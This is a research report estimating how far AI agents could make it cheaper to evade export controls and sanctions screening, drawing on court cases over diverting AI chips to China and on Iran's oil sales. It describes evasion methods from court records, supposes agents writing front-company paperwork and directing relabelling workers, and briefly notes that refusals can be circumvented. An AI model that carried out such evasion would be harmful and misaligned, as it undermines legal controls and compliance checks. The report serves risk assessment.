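# Measuring AI agents' capacity to evade export controls and sanctions screening

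## How export controls and sanctions screening work

Export controls prohibit sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. Economic sanctions bar dealings with particular people, companies, ships or whole countries. Banks and traders comply with sanctions largely through sanctions screening, which means checking customers, counterparties and payments against official lists. Smugglers evade export controls through diversion, in which they buy goods in a sale that looks lawful and send them on to a forbidden destination or user. Sanctioned states evade sanctions by trading and banking through companies that other people appear to own.

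Much of the work of evading export controls and sanctions is clerical, such as registering companies, writing to suppliers, filling in forms and answering a compliance officer's questions. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or a payment account, could plausibly take over some of it. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows an agent through a whole evasion scheme, so any assessment of whether agents make evasion cheaper has to combine court records, tests of screening software, AI benchmarks and recorded misuse. Most of that evidence concerns individual checks, which come from export control and sanctions law.

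### Export controls

The US regime matters most for AI chips because the leading designers, Nvidia and AMD, are American and US jurisdiction extends to their products abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the regime through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. *International Sanctions, Export Controls and Tariffs* (Devot, Gellie and colleagues, 2025) describes the main tools used to decide whether an exporter needs a licence.

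An exporter first classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which sorts items under code numbers and gives the reasons for controlling each. AI chips for data centres fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The exporter then checks the destination, for most items on a Country Chart that matches reasons for control with countries. Advanced chipmaking equipment may need a licence for China, for example, while basic consumer electronics do not. Next, the exporter checks the customer against the Entity List, which contains foreign companies, institutes and individuals whose activities BIS considers contrary to US interests. A sale to one of them can need a licence even when the same item could be sold to another firm in the same country without one.

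Some rules forbid unlicensed sales for certain uses, such as weapons programmes, if the exporter has "knowledge" of the intended use. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts. BIS also publishes examples of red flags, which are facts about a transaction that should prompt further questions, and it expects sellers to resolve any they encounter before shipping.

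An exporter who needs a licence sends BIS the technical specifications, a statement of the end use and a certification from the end user, the party that will use the goods. Officials then decide under a published policy, which may be "case-by-case review" or a "presumption of denial" (in practice, nearly always a refusal). The licensing rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and, under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, foreign-made goods that derive from US technology, such as an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

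BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent. Criminal liability requires a knowing and wilful violation, and each count carries up to 20 years in prison.

### Sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US sanctions. Some cover whole territories, such as North Korea, Iran, Cuba and parts of Ukraine under Russian occupation. Others target people, companies and cryptocurrency wallets, which OFAC puts on its list of Specially Designated Nationals. An American who holds property belonging to someone on that list must freeze it. The listed person still owns the property but cannot move it, and Americans may not do business with them unless OFAC grants a licence.

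Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, the freeze also covers unlisted entities in which listed persons hold, directly or indirectly, a stake of 50 percent or more. The rule applies at each link in a chain of ownership. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the freeze covers both companies, although the listed person's economic share of B is only a quarter. To comply, a bank needs to know the beneficial owner of each customer, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if the register names someone else.

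The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to copy this rule for its own lists in September 2025 but suspended the attempt that November as part of trade negotiations with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, the freeze automatically covers majority-owned subsidiaries of companies on OFAC's list, but those of companies on the Entity List do not inherit their parents' restrictions.

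Sanctions violations generally carry strict liability, so a company can owe a penalty even if it did not know whom it was dealing with. Having a good compliance programme and voluntarily disclosing the violation both reduce the penalty. A customer's address may reveal little about who owns or controls it. Devot and colleagues describe a settlement in which American Life Insurance Company paid $178,421 over insurance policies for schools and other organisations in the United Arab Emirates that the government of Iran owned or controlled. OFAC also has some influence over banks outside the United States, because foreign banks that serve Russia's military industry risk being sanctioned themselves.

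Britain and the European Union have the same two regimes but administer them differently. In the EU, the Council adopts sanctions for the whole bloc and a common regulation lists dual-use goods, but national authorities issue licences and punish violations. In Britain, the Department for Business and Trade licenses exports, and an office inside the Treasury enforces asset freezes. Since 2022, Britain has been able to impose civil penalties for financial sanctions breaches without proof of knowledge, whereas EU sanctions regulations excuse a firm that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was committing a breach. The larger difference for a screening team is probably that Britain and the EU extend a freeze to companies that a listed person controls, even through a minority stake, while OFAC's rule depends on ownership alone. A control test covers more companies but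 is harder to apply, because control can rest on a family tie or a side agreement that no register records.

### One chip sale through the checks

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders two hundred AI servers from an American manufacturer through a distributor in Singapore. The manufacturer's compliance staff classify the servers, screen the names of everyone in the deal and carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks and sellers use to establish a customer's identity and ownership before doing business. They want to know who owns the buyer, where the data centre is and who will rent its computing power. The buyer could be a front company, which appears to be the real buyer but acts for someone else, or a shell company, which has no real business but can still hold accounts and sign contracts. To find out, the staff rely mostly on what the buyer sends them, along with public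 registers and web searches.

The distributor usually knows the customer better because it took the order. It also has its own duties, because passing the servers on is a re-export or a domestic transfer under the same US regulations. But it earns its margin only if the sale goes through.

Next, a freight forwarder books the transport. The forwarder or the exporter files the shipment's details with the US government's Automated Export System, including the goods, their value, the recipient and any licence number. The forwarder sees the actual delivery instructions, which the manufacturer may not see. BIS treats a forwarding company listed as the final recipient as one of its standard red flags. Customs officers compare the filing with the cargo documents and the licence. They can hold a shipment and open the crates, but they open only a small share of the cargo that passes through.

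Meanwhile, the buyer's money moves through one or more banks, which see the payment and the paperwork but not the servers. A bank screens the names in the payment and may notice that the payer is not the company on the invoice.

BIS also stations officers abroad who visit buyers before it grants a licence or after delivery. They can check whether the machines are at the location given in the licence application. Exporters must keep their records for five years, so investigators can reconstruct a sale long after everyone in the chain has approved it.

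Each of these steps is a potential chokepoint, which an evasion scheme must pass and where a check can stop it. The manufacturer, distributor, forwarder and bank mostly compare documents with other documents and with lists. Only the customs officer and the inspector routinely have the chance to look at the hardware. This difference matters for AI agents because they can easily produce documents but cannot physically place a server where an inspector expects to find one.

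The official forms take little time to complete. In the paperwork estimates that accompany its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates about 30 minutes for a licence application and 3 minutes for an export filing. Those figures exclude most of the work of setting up a company and giving it a consistent story, but they suggest that an agent that only filled in forms faster would save a smuggler very little time.

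### One payment through the checks

A payment passes through a shorter chain. If the Malaysian company pays the manufacturer in dollars, its bank sends the money to the manufacturer's bank, probably through a large bank in New York. Each bank uses screening software to compare the names of the payer, the recipient and the other banks, and often any free text in the payment message, with the names on the sanctions lists. Exact comparison would miss different spellings of the same Russian, Arabic or Chinese name, so the software computes a similarity score for each pair and raises an alert, meaning a possible match, when the score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen.

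With a low threshold, the software catches more variant spellings but also stops more innocent people with common names. Staff have to review the resulting alerts. If a bank handled 500,000 payments a day and 1 percent of them triggered alerts, it would have 5,000 alerts to settle each day. At five minutes each, they would occupy about fifty analysts full time. Banks therefore have a strong reason to automate the clearing of alerts.

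An analyst reviewing an alert compares details beyond the name, such as date of birth, address, nationality or company registration number, and may ask the sending bank for more. If the details rule out a match, the analyst clears the alert and the payment proceeds. Otherwise the case goes to a senior officer, who can release, reject or block the payment. A bank rejects a payment when the transaction breaks the rules but no sanctioned party has an interest in the money. Blocking puts the money in a frozen account. In the United States, the bank must report a rejected or blocked payment to OFAC within ten business days.

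Name matching cannot catch every blocked company, whatever threshold the bank sets. OFAC's list does not contain every company covered by the 50 percent rule, so a payment from an unlisted subsidiary raises no alert unless the bank has ownership data from its own KYC files or a commercial database. The quality of screening therefore depends a good deal on what the bank asked when the customer opened the account.

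### The chip rules in force in December 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly. Two changes from the past year determine the current rules.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) turned the announcement into policy, and the rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations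 per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the H200's TPP is about 15,800.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter must meet strict conditions. It must certify that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment on US soil. The Chinese buyer must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users with ties to any of eight countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that shipments to China from outside the United States still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore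 go from Taiwan to the United States for testing and incur a 25 percent import duty on entry.

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, as AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. The Chinese government had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a Chinese control is holding those chips back.

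The other change is an interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that tightens controls for five more countries, for rented computing power and for chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. The imaginary Malaysian sale above would therefore need a licence, unless the servers were going to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia.

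Export controls did not previously cover rented computing power, because BIS had held since 2009 that giving a foreign customer remote use of a computer was not an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent one in a third country. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", so it is wider than the restriction on data centres in embargoed countries that Johnson (2026) described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

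"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, and that the duty also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, like those used by online shops and social networks, are exempt.

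Enforcing the remote-access control requires evidence of who rents a server, which an inspector cannot get by looking at the hardware. The rule requires data centres and chip sellers to investigate their customers, including direct and indirect ownership, so it relies on know-your-customer (KYC) checks more than the older controls on physical shipments did.

BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre chip controlled under 3A090 unless the company that fabricates or packages it can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule leaves these companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption when they work for a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised, and the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

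More changes may come soon. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Congress is close to adding three bills on chip exports to the annual defence act, a plan reported in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). None of the three bills was law as of 5 December.

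Since September 2026, under Executive Order 14434, US government documents have used "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule are ordinary AI chips.

### Capability, propensity and uplift

People who evaluate AI models distinguish capability, propensity and uplift, which can all be illustrated with the questionnaire a chip seller sends to new customers. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, such as writing a front company's answers well enough that an experienced compliance officer would accept them. Propensity is what the model tends to do, including whether it refuses when a user asks for those answers. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Measuring it here means comparing brokers who have the model with similar brokers who have only a search engine and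 their old paperwork. A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on another. A model might write flawless answers and still give no uplift to a broker who has written them for years, and a model that refuses every such request may still be highly capable once someone finds a way around the refusal.

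## What the chip-smuggling prosecutions show

Court files contain the fullest public accounts of how people get AI chips past the checks described above and how investigators find them. Seven cases, six American and one Taiwanese, became public between August 2025 and October 2026.

The court documents in these cases differ in how firmly they establish the facts. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn statement, written to persuade a judge that there is probable cause. An American indictment lists charges that a grand jury approved after hearing only the prosecution's side. Defendants can contest everything in either document, and the law presumes them innocent. A guilty plea is stronger evidence because the defendant admits the offence. Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global have pleaded guilty in Houston, as has Willy Sun, a broker in the Super Micro case in New York, but most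 of the other claims in these prosecutions are still allegations.

### Small resellers

The simplest schemes used a small American company that bought chips as if for itself or for a customer in Southeast Asia. One such company, Janford Realtor in Tampa, never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, and two other men bought Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. One of those two men, Brian Raymond, owned an Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied the chips.

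The indictment covers four exports. The first two took 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The group allegedly used fake contracts, lied about the destination and received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. Four hundred chips would fill only about 50 servers, so this operation was small compared with the other cases.

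PC Gamer's *Alleged three-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions of dollars* describes ALX Solutions, in California, as a company of three, in which Chuan Geng handled the finances and Shiwei Yang was secretary. Prosecutors accuse the two of illegally exporting AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars between October 2022 and July 2025. The complaint, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), alleges that ALX received no payments from the companies to which it supposedly exported. Instead, it alleges, the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators tracked the shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. They also searched ALX's office and seized the pair's phones, which contained messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia, according to the Department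 of Justice.

Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles, was the largest of the three resellers. Its owner, Greg Lui, is charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) describes one order. In January 2024, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list correctly indicated that they held controlled chips, but prosecutors say the stated end user was false. That March, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

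The payments from Lui's customers were also odd. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Shipping companies usually carry other people's goods, so a seller had good reason to ask why two of them were buying servers on this scale. But the export papers looked valid when the servers left, because Malaysia and Singapore did not then require licences (EconoTimes, 2026, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*). They have required them since the November 2026 rule.

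### Operation Gatekeeper

The Houston investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, uncovered a larger network. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. The scheme received more than $50 million in funding from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

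Two sworn complaints from late 2025 describe the daily work of smuggling in unusual detail. Christopher O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Fanyue Gong, who owns a Brooklyn technology company, alleges that buyers obtained chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. The chips went to several American warehouses, where workers Gong had hired as "engineers" replaced Nvidia's labels with those of Sandkyan, apparently a fake company. The export filings described them as ordinary parts, such as adapters.

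One of these workers told agents that he had relabelled chips four or five times. He got the addresses from an encrypted group chat of 20 to 30 people, drove to the warehouses in Gong's vehicle, and was paid in cash or by cheque. He was trained by someone who had since gone back to China. Gong never told him why he was relabelling the chips, but he had seen videos about the export restrictions and suspected that it "was not a good thing."

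A US logistics company stored the goods for a Chinese one. The orders it received gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but omitted the contents, which such paperwork normally includes. On 10 May 2025, agents interviewed the company's representative, who told them that 14 pallets were in New Jersey and another 26 were on their way, and gave them delivery orders and photographs. Two days later, agents visited the warehouse, one of them undercover, and saw people relabelling the chips. BIS then detained the goods.

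According to a second *Criminal Complaint* (Tyler Fox, 2025), the intended recipient believed that the undercover agent had stolen the chips, and a co-conspirator offered $1 million for their release, to be paid only after an inspection. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped arrange six inspectors, at least four of them his employees, and agreed to make sure they did not mention China.

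Yuan and others then allegedly made up a false account of the customer to persuade BIS to release the goods. They discussed it in detail, but one of Yuan's employees had agreed to give investigators information. When an employee was told to put fake labels on a separate batch of chips, Yuan allegedly advised against it because the labels would look suspicious.

### Insiders at the manufacturers

Two cases involve people who worked for the companies that design or build the hardware. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, acknowledged in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that all three were associated with the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, sat on the board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a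 manager in Taiwan. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The servers allegedly went, usually through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. To get Super Micro to approve the orders, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly supplied false documents that named Company-1 as the end user. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the payments passed through financial institutions in New York.

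Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, though the amount that reached China may be smaller. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth was diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Super Micro's compliance staff and the Commerce Department both wanted to see the servers. According to prosecutors, the defendants prepared thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China and displayed them where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. Before the Commerce Department's inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

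Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the March charges. According to EconoTimes, which dates the plea agreement to 12 November, Sun must give information and testify if prosecutors ask. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a conspiracy, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

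In the other insider case, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 reached China and 56 never left Taiwan. Fifty of the 74 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan, and some created fake websites and falsified information.

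Two of the nine had worked for Super Micro. Another is an Nvidia manager, also named Chang but apparently unconnected with the New York case. Prosecutors call him the "key figure" because he authorised the release of the chips, and they want the maximum five-year sentence for him and three others. Super Micro says its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the arrest of its two former employees.

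### Orders that never shipped

One alleged smuggling scheme relied almost entirely on paperwork and appears to have delivered no servers. Prosecutors allege that Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English tried to buy thousands of servers through fake buyers in Thailand (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which held chips that needed a licence for China. A company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. The group then tried to order 500 more, but that deal also failed.

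The trio seem to have found it easy to fake documents. When Kelly mentioned another company's convincing website, pitch decks and financial records, English allegedly replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier. Although AI agents could not yet do much office work, the trio's difficulty was getting a seller to believe the documents. Their messages later became evidence. Zheng allegedly told Kelly to delete every mention of China from a sales pitch and said that nobody could use mere talk against them.

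### The cases side by side

The last column of the table lists the evidence investigators are known to have used, which may not be what first alerted them.

| Case and status | Apparent buyer | False statement | Transit country | Inspection | Payment | People needed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa; charges, November 2025 | A "realtor" with no property business | Destination; fake contracts | Malaysia, Thailand | None known | Over $3.89 million from China | Four defendants, including a supplier | First lead unknown; agents stopped two shipments |
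| ALX Solutions, California; charges, August 2025 | Recipients named in export papers | Recipient and destination | Singapore, Malaysia | None known | From Hong Kong and China, none from the stated recipients | A company of three, plus forwarders | Shipment and payment records; seized phones |
| Earthmade, Los Angeles; charges, October 2026 | Permitted end users abroad | End user and destination | Malaysia, Singapore | None known | Over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies | The owner, co-conspirators and shippers | First lead unknown; an email to a Malaysian official is evidence |
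| Gatekeeper, Houston; two guilty pleas, two men charged | Customers in the US, Taiwan or Thailand | Buyer, brand and type of goods | Singapore, Malaysia | Six inspectors for the smugglers; agents at the warehouse | Over $50 million from China | Buyers, relabellers, warehouse staff and inspectors | A logistics firm's representative, an undercover agent and an employee |
| Super Micro, New York; one guilty plea, two men charged | Company-1 in Southeast Asia | Company-1 as end user | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Company audit; Commerce Department visit | Through New York institutions | Two company insiders, brokers, Company-1's executives and a logistics firm | First lead unknown; camera footage and messages are evidence |
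| English, Kelly and Zheng; allegations, March 2026 | Companies in Thailand | End-user certificates | Thailand, as planned | None known | No completed purchase known | Three partners and phony buyers | Compliance controls stopped an order; chat messages are evidence |
| Keelung, Taiwan; charges, August 2026 | Included a company in Japan | Fake websites and false information | Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong; none for 16 servers | Site checks required for larger orders; result unknown | Unknown | Nine defendants, including insiders | Super Micro's cooperation |

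All seven cases in the table involved a false statement about the buyer or the destination. In the Janford, ALX, Earthmade and Gatekeeper cases, the money came from China or from shipping companies, although the export papers named other customers. A bank that saw only a lawful company's name on a wire transfer might have had no reason to stop it, but someone who could compare the transfer with the export papers would have had a better chance of noticing the mismatch.

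No official account describes a match on a sanctions or export-control list exposing a scheme. Prosecutors often keep their first lead secret, so such a match may have played a part. But most of these schemes relied on companies that were probably not on any list.

### Desk work and physical work

Much of the work in these cases was writing and coordination. People created websites and financial records, ordered servers, drew up contracts and end-user certificates, completed export filings and prepared answers for officials. They also tracked orders, prices and deliveries across several countries and languages. An AI agent could plausibly do much of this for several front companies at once.

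That could matter most for small teams. ALX had three people, and the English group had three partners. If an agent wrote the documents and answered the emails, one person might run a scheme that now takes three. The agent could also reduce mistakes, such as giving two sellers different addresses for the same company.

Better documents would not have solved every paperwork problem, though. Yuan needed a cover story for chips that BIS already held, and it had to convince investigators who had an informant in Yuan's office. ALX's papers named customers who had never paid. A model might have written a better explanation in either case, but it could not have changed the bank records or what the informant knew.

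Other work required people and physical space. Someone had to receive pallets, open boxes, remove labels, repack servers and load trucks. The Super Micro defendants allegedly needed thousands of replicas, a warehouse to display them in and people to meet the inspectors.

An agent might nevertheless direct the people who do the physical work. The Gatekeeper relabellers already received their instructions by encrypted chat, and at least one didn't know who the customer was. Software could in principle send out addresses and arrange payments. This would remove one conspirator and perhaps make the others easier to manage, but the workers could still talk to investigators, as a relabeller, a logistics representative and an employee of an IT company did in Houston.

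The hardest thing for an AI agent to replace may be a trusted insider at the manufacturer. Liaw and Steven Chang allegedly used their positions at Super Micro to win approval for Company-1's orders, and the Nvidia manager in Keelung allegedly authorised the release of the chips. A forged questionnaire, however good, does not give an outsider that authority. The English group allegedly had fake buyers and certificates but no known insider, and it failed twice.

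Insiders were not always necessary. Lui allegedly moved more than $300 million of servers without any publicly identified accomplice at a manufacturer. But Lui owned a real computer business, which according to Kovar offered a range of Supermicro-based servers. Such a trading history takes time and money to build, and a large order needs capital or a buyer willing to pay in advance. An agent could help a new company look established. The seven court cases don't show whether experienced compliance staff would be convinced, so this would need to be tested in experiments.

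### What the cases leave out

Enforcement records omit smugglers who have not been caught, who may be more careful than those in the table. They also omit most of the clumsy attempts that sellers turned away after a few emails, because those rarely lead to an arrest. The cases are therefore not enough to estimate how often a check works or what share of smugglers eventually face charges.

The prosecuted cases also overrepresent schemes that left good evidence. ALX's phones and the English group's chats made it easier to bring charges, and a group that wrote less down would be harder to prosecute. If agents took over some of the coordination, there might be fewer accomplices to cooperate with investigators. But agents could also leave detailed logs with an AI company or on a seized computer. It is unclear from these cases which effect would be larger.

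Geography also affects which cases are prosecuted, because American investigators can search an office in California more easily than one in Malaysia. All six American cases involve people or property within their reach. A foreign company that bought chips lawfully and resold them abroad might never come to their attention. None of the cases involves remote access, because the export rules did not cover it until November 2026.

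Indictments also come long after the conduct they charge. David Rybicki, a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said most investigations take years to develop. The American cases mainly concern conduct between 2022 and 2025, when AI agents were much weaker than they are now. If smugglers began relying on agents in 2026, the indictments might not appear until 2028 or later. The absence of AI from the current cases is therefore only weak evidence that smugglers are not using it.

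Cases that reach court may still leave some facts unsettled. When a defendant pleads guilty, the evidence is not tested at trial. EconoTimes reviewed five American prosecutions and reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of them, which it does not identify. Such a ruling may concern how investigators obtained the evidence, and would not necessarily mean that the alleged shipment never happened.

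### Estimates of total smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

There are two basic ways to make an estimate of this kind. An analyst can add up the deals reported by journalists and prosecutors, remove duplicates, and multiply the total to allow for unreported ones. Or the analyst can take the number of chips sold to a transit country and subtract the number that data centres there could plausibly be using. The first method depends heavily on the multiplier, for which there is little evidence. The second can overcount smuggled chips, because some of the unused ones may be waiting for a building or a power connection.

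The court cases allow a rough estimate of the number of chips involved. Lui's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, or about $35,000 per chip if each held eight GPUs, as is usual for this class of server. At that price, Lui's $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, Gatekeeper's $160 million about 4,600, and Company-1's $2.5 billion about 71,000. The 74 Keelung servers would hold 592 chips, and Janford exported 400. Assuming another 1,000 for ALX, the total is about 86,000 chips.

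This is probably too high. Newer servers cost more, the Gatekeeper figure includes attempted exports, and some of Company-1's purchases may not have gone to China. Counting only the $510 million that prosecutors trace to China in the spring of 2025 reduces the total to about 30,000. The seven cases, spread over more than three years, therefore total between a fifth and three-fifths of the think tank's median for 2024 alone.

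The cases also cast some doubt on the low end of the think tank's range. At $35,000 per chip, the $176 million that Earthmade received from the two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024 would have bought about 5,000 chips. If only 10,000 chips reached China illegally that year, one reseller near Los Angeles would have supplied half of them, unless much of the money paid for something else. A share that large is possible but seems unlikely.

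By the same arithmetic, the cases public in February 2026 involved about 6,000 chips. The Super Micro indictment the following month raised the total to as many as 77,000. With so few cases, there is little basis for judging whether another scheme of that size remains undiscovered.

The number of smuggling schemes may matter more than the number of chips when judging the effect of AI agents. If most smuggled chips pass through a few large operations with insiders, making the paperwork easier would probably change little. If they pass through hundreds of small resellers, each with its own company, customers and cover story, an agent could save far more labour. Estimates of total volume do not show which is the case.

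## What sanctions enforcement records show

Official records on Iran, North Korea and Russia contain much more about payments than the chip prosecutions do, because a sanctioned government needs companies and bank accounts it can use repeatedly. It has to keep selling exports, paying suppliers and importing parts for as long as the sanctions last, whereas a chip smuggler can profit from one delivery and then close the company that handled it.

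### How Iran sells oil

*China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (Ayres and Tsering, 2025) describes a typical sale of Iranian oil to China. Ayres and Tsering work for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A Chinese refinery or middleman first sends a letter of intent to an Iranian front company in Hong Kong. Once they agree terms, that company sends an invoice to another Iranian front company, which poses as the shipper and supplies papers giving the oil a false origin, such as Malaysia. The oil travels in the "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers, which have obscure owners and often cannot get conventional insurance. Crews often pump the oil from one ship to another at sea. The buyer usually pays within 45 days.

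Sanctions evasion is routine and happens on a large scale. In 2024, China bought more than 90 percent of Iran's crude exports, which were worth $46.7 billion. Chinese customs authorities reported no oil imports from Iran but growing imports from Malaysia, Oman and the United Arab Emirates.

Small independent refineries pay for much of the oil in renminbi, often through provincial banks that do little business in dollars and are therefore less exposed to American sanctions. Iranian exchange houses then use front companies abroad to convert the money into dollars or euros. Some of the money stays in China. Ayres and Tsering cite an estimate that buyers paid $8.4 billion in 2024 to a Chinese financial institution called Chuxin, which then financed Chinese contractors building infrastructure in Iran.

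Iran sells its oil at $10 to $30 a barrel below the world benchmark. The campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran estimated that China imported 1.6 million barrels of Iranian oil a day in July 2025. At that rate the discount would cost Iran between $5.8 billion and $17.5 billion a year, although part of it is probably due to Iran having almost no other customers and so little bargaining power. A thousand clerks earning $50,000 each would cost $50 million a year, so even AI agents that did all the paperwork for free would hardly change the economics of this trade.

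### North Korea's front companies

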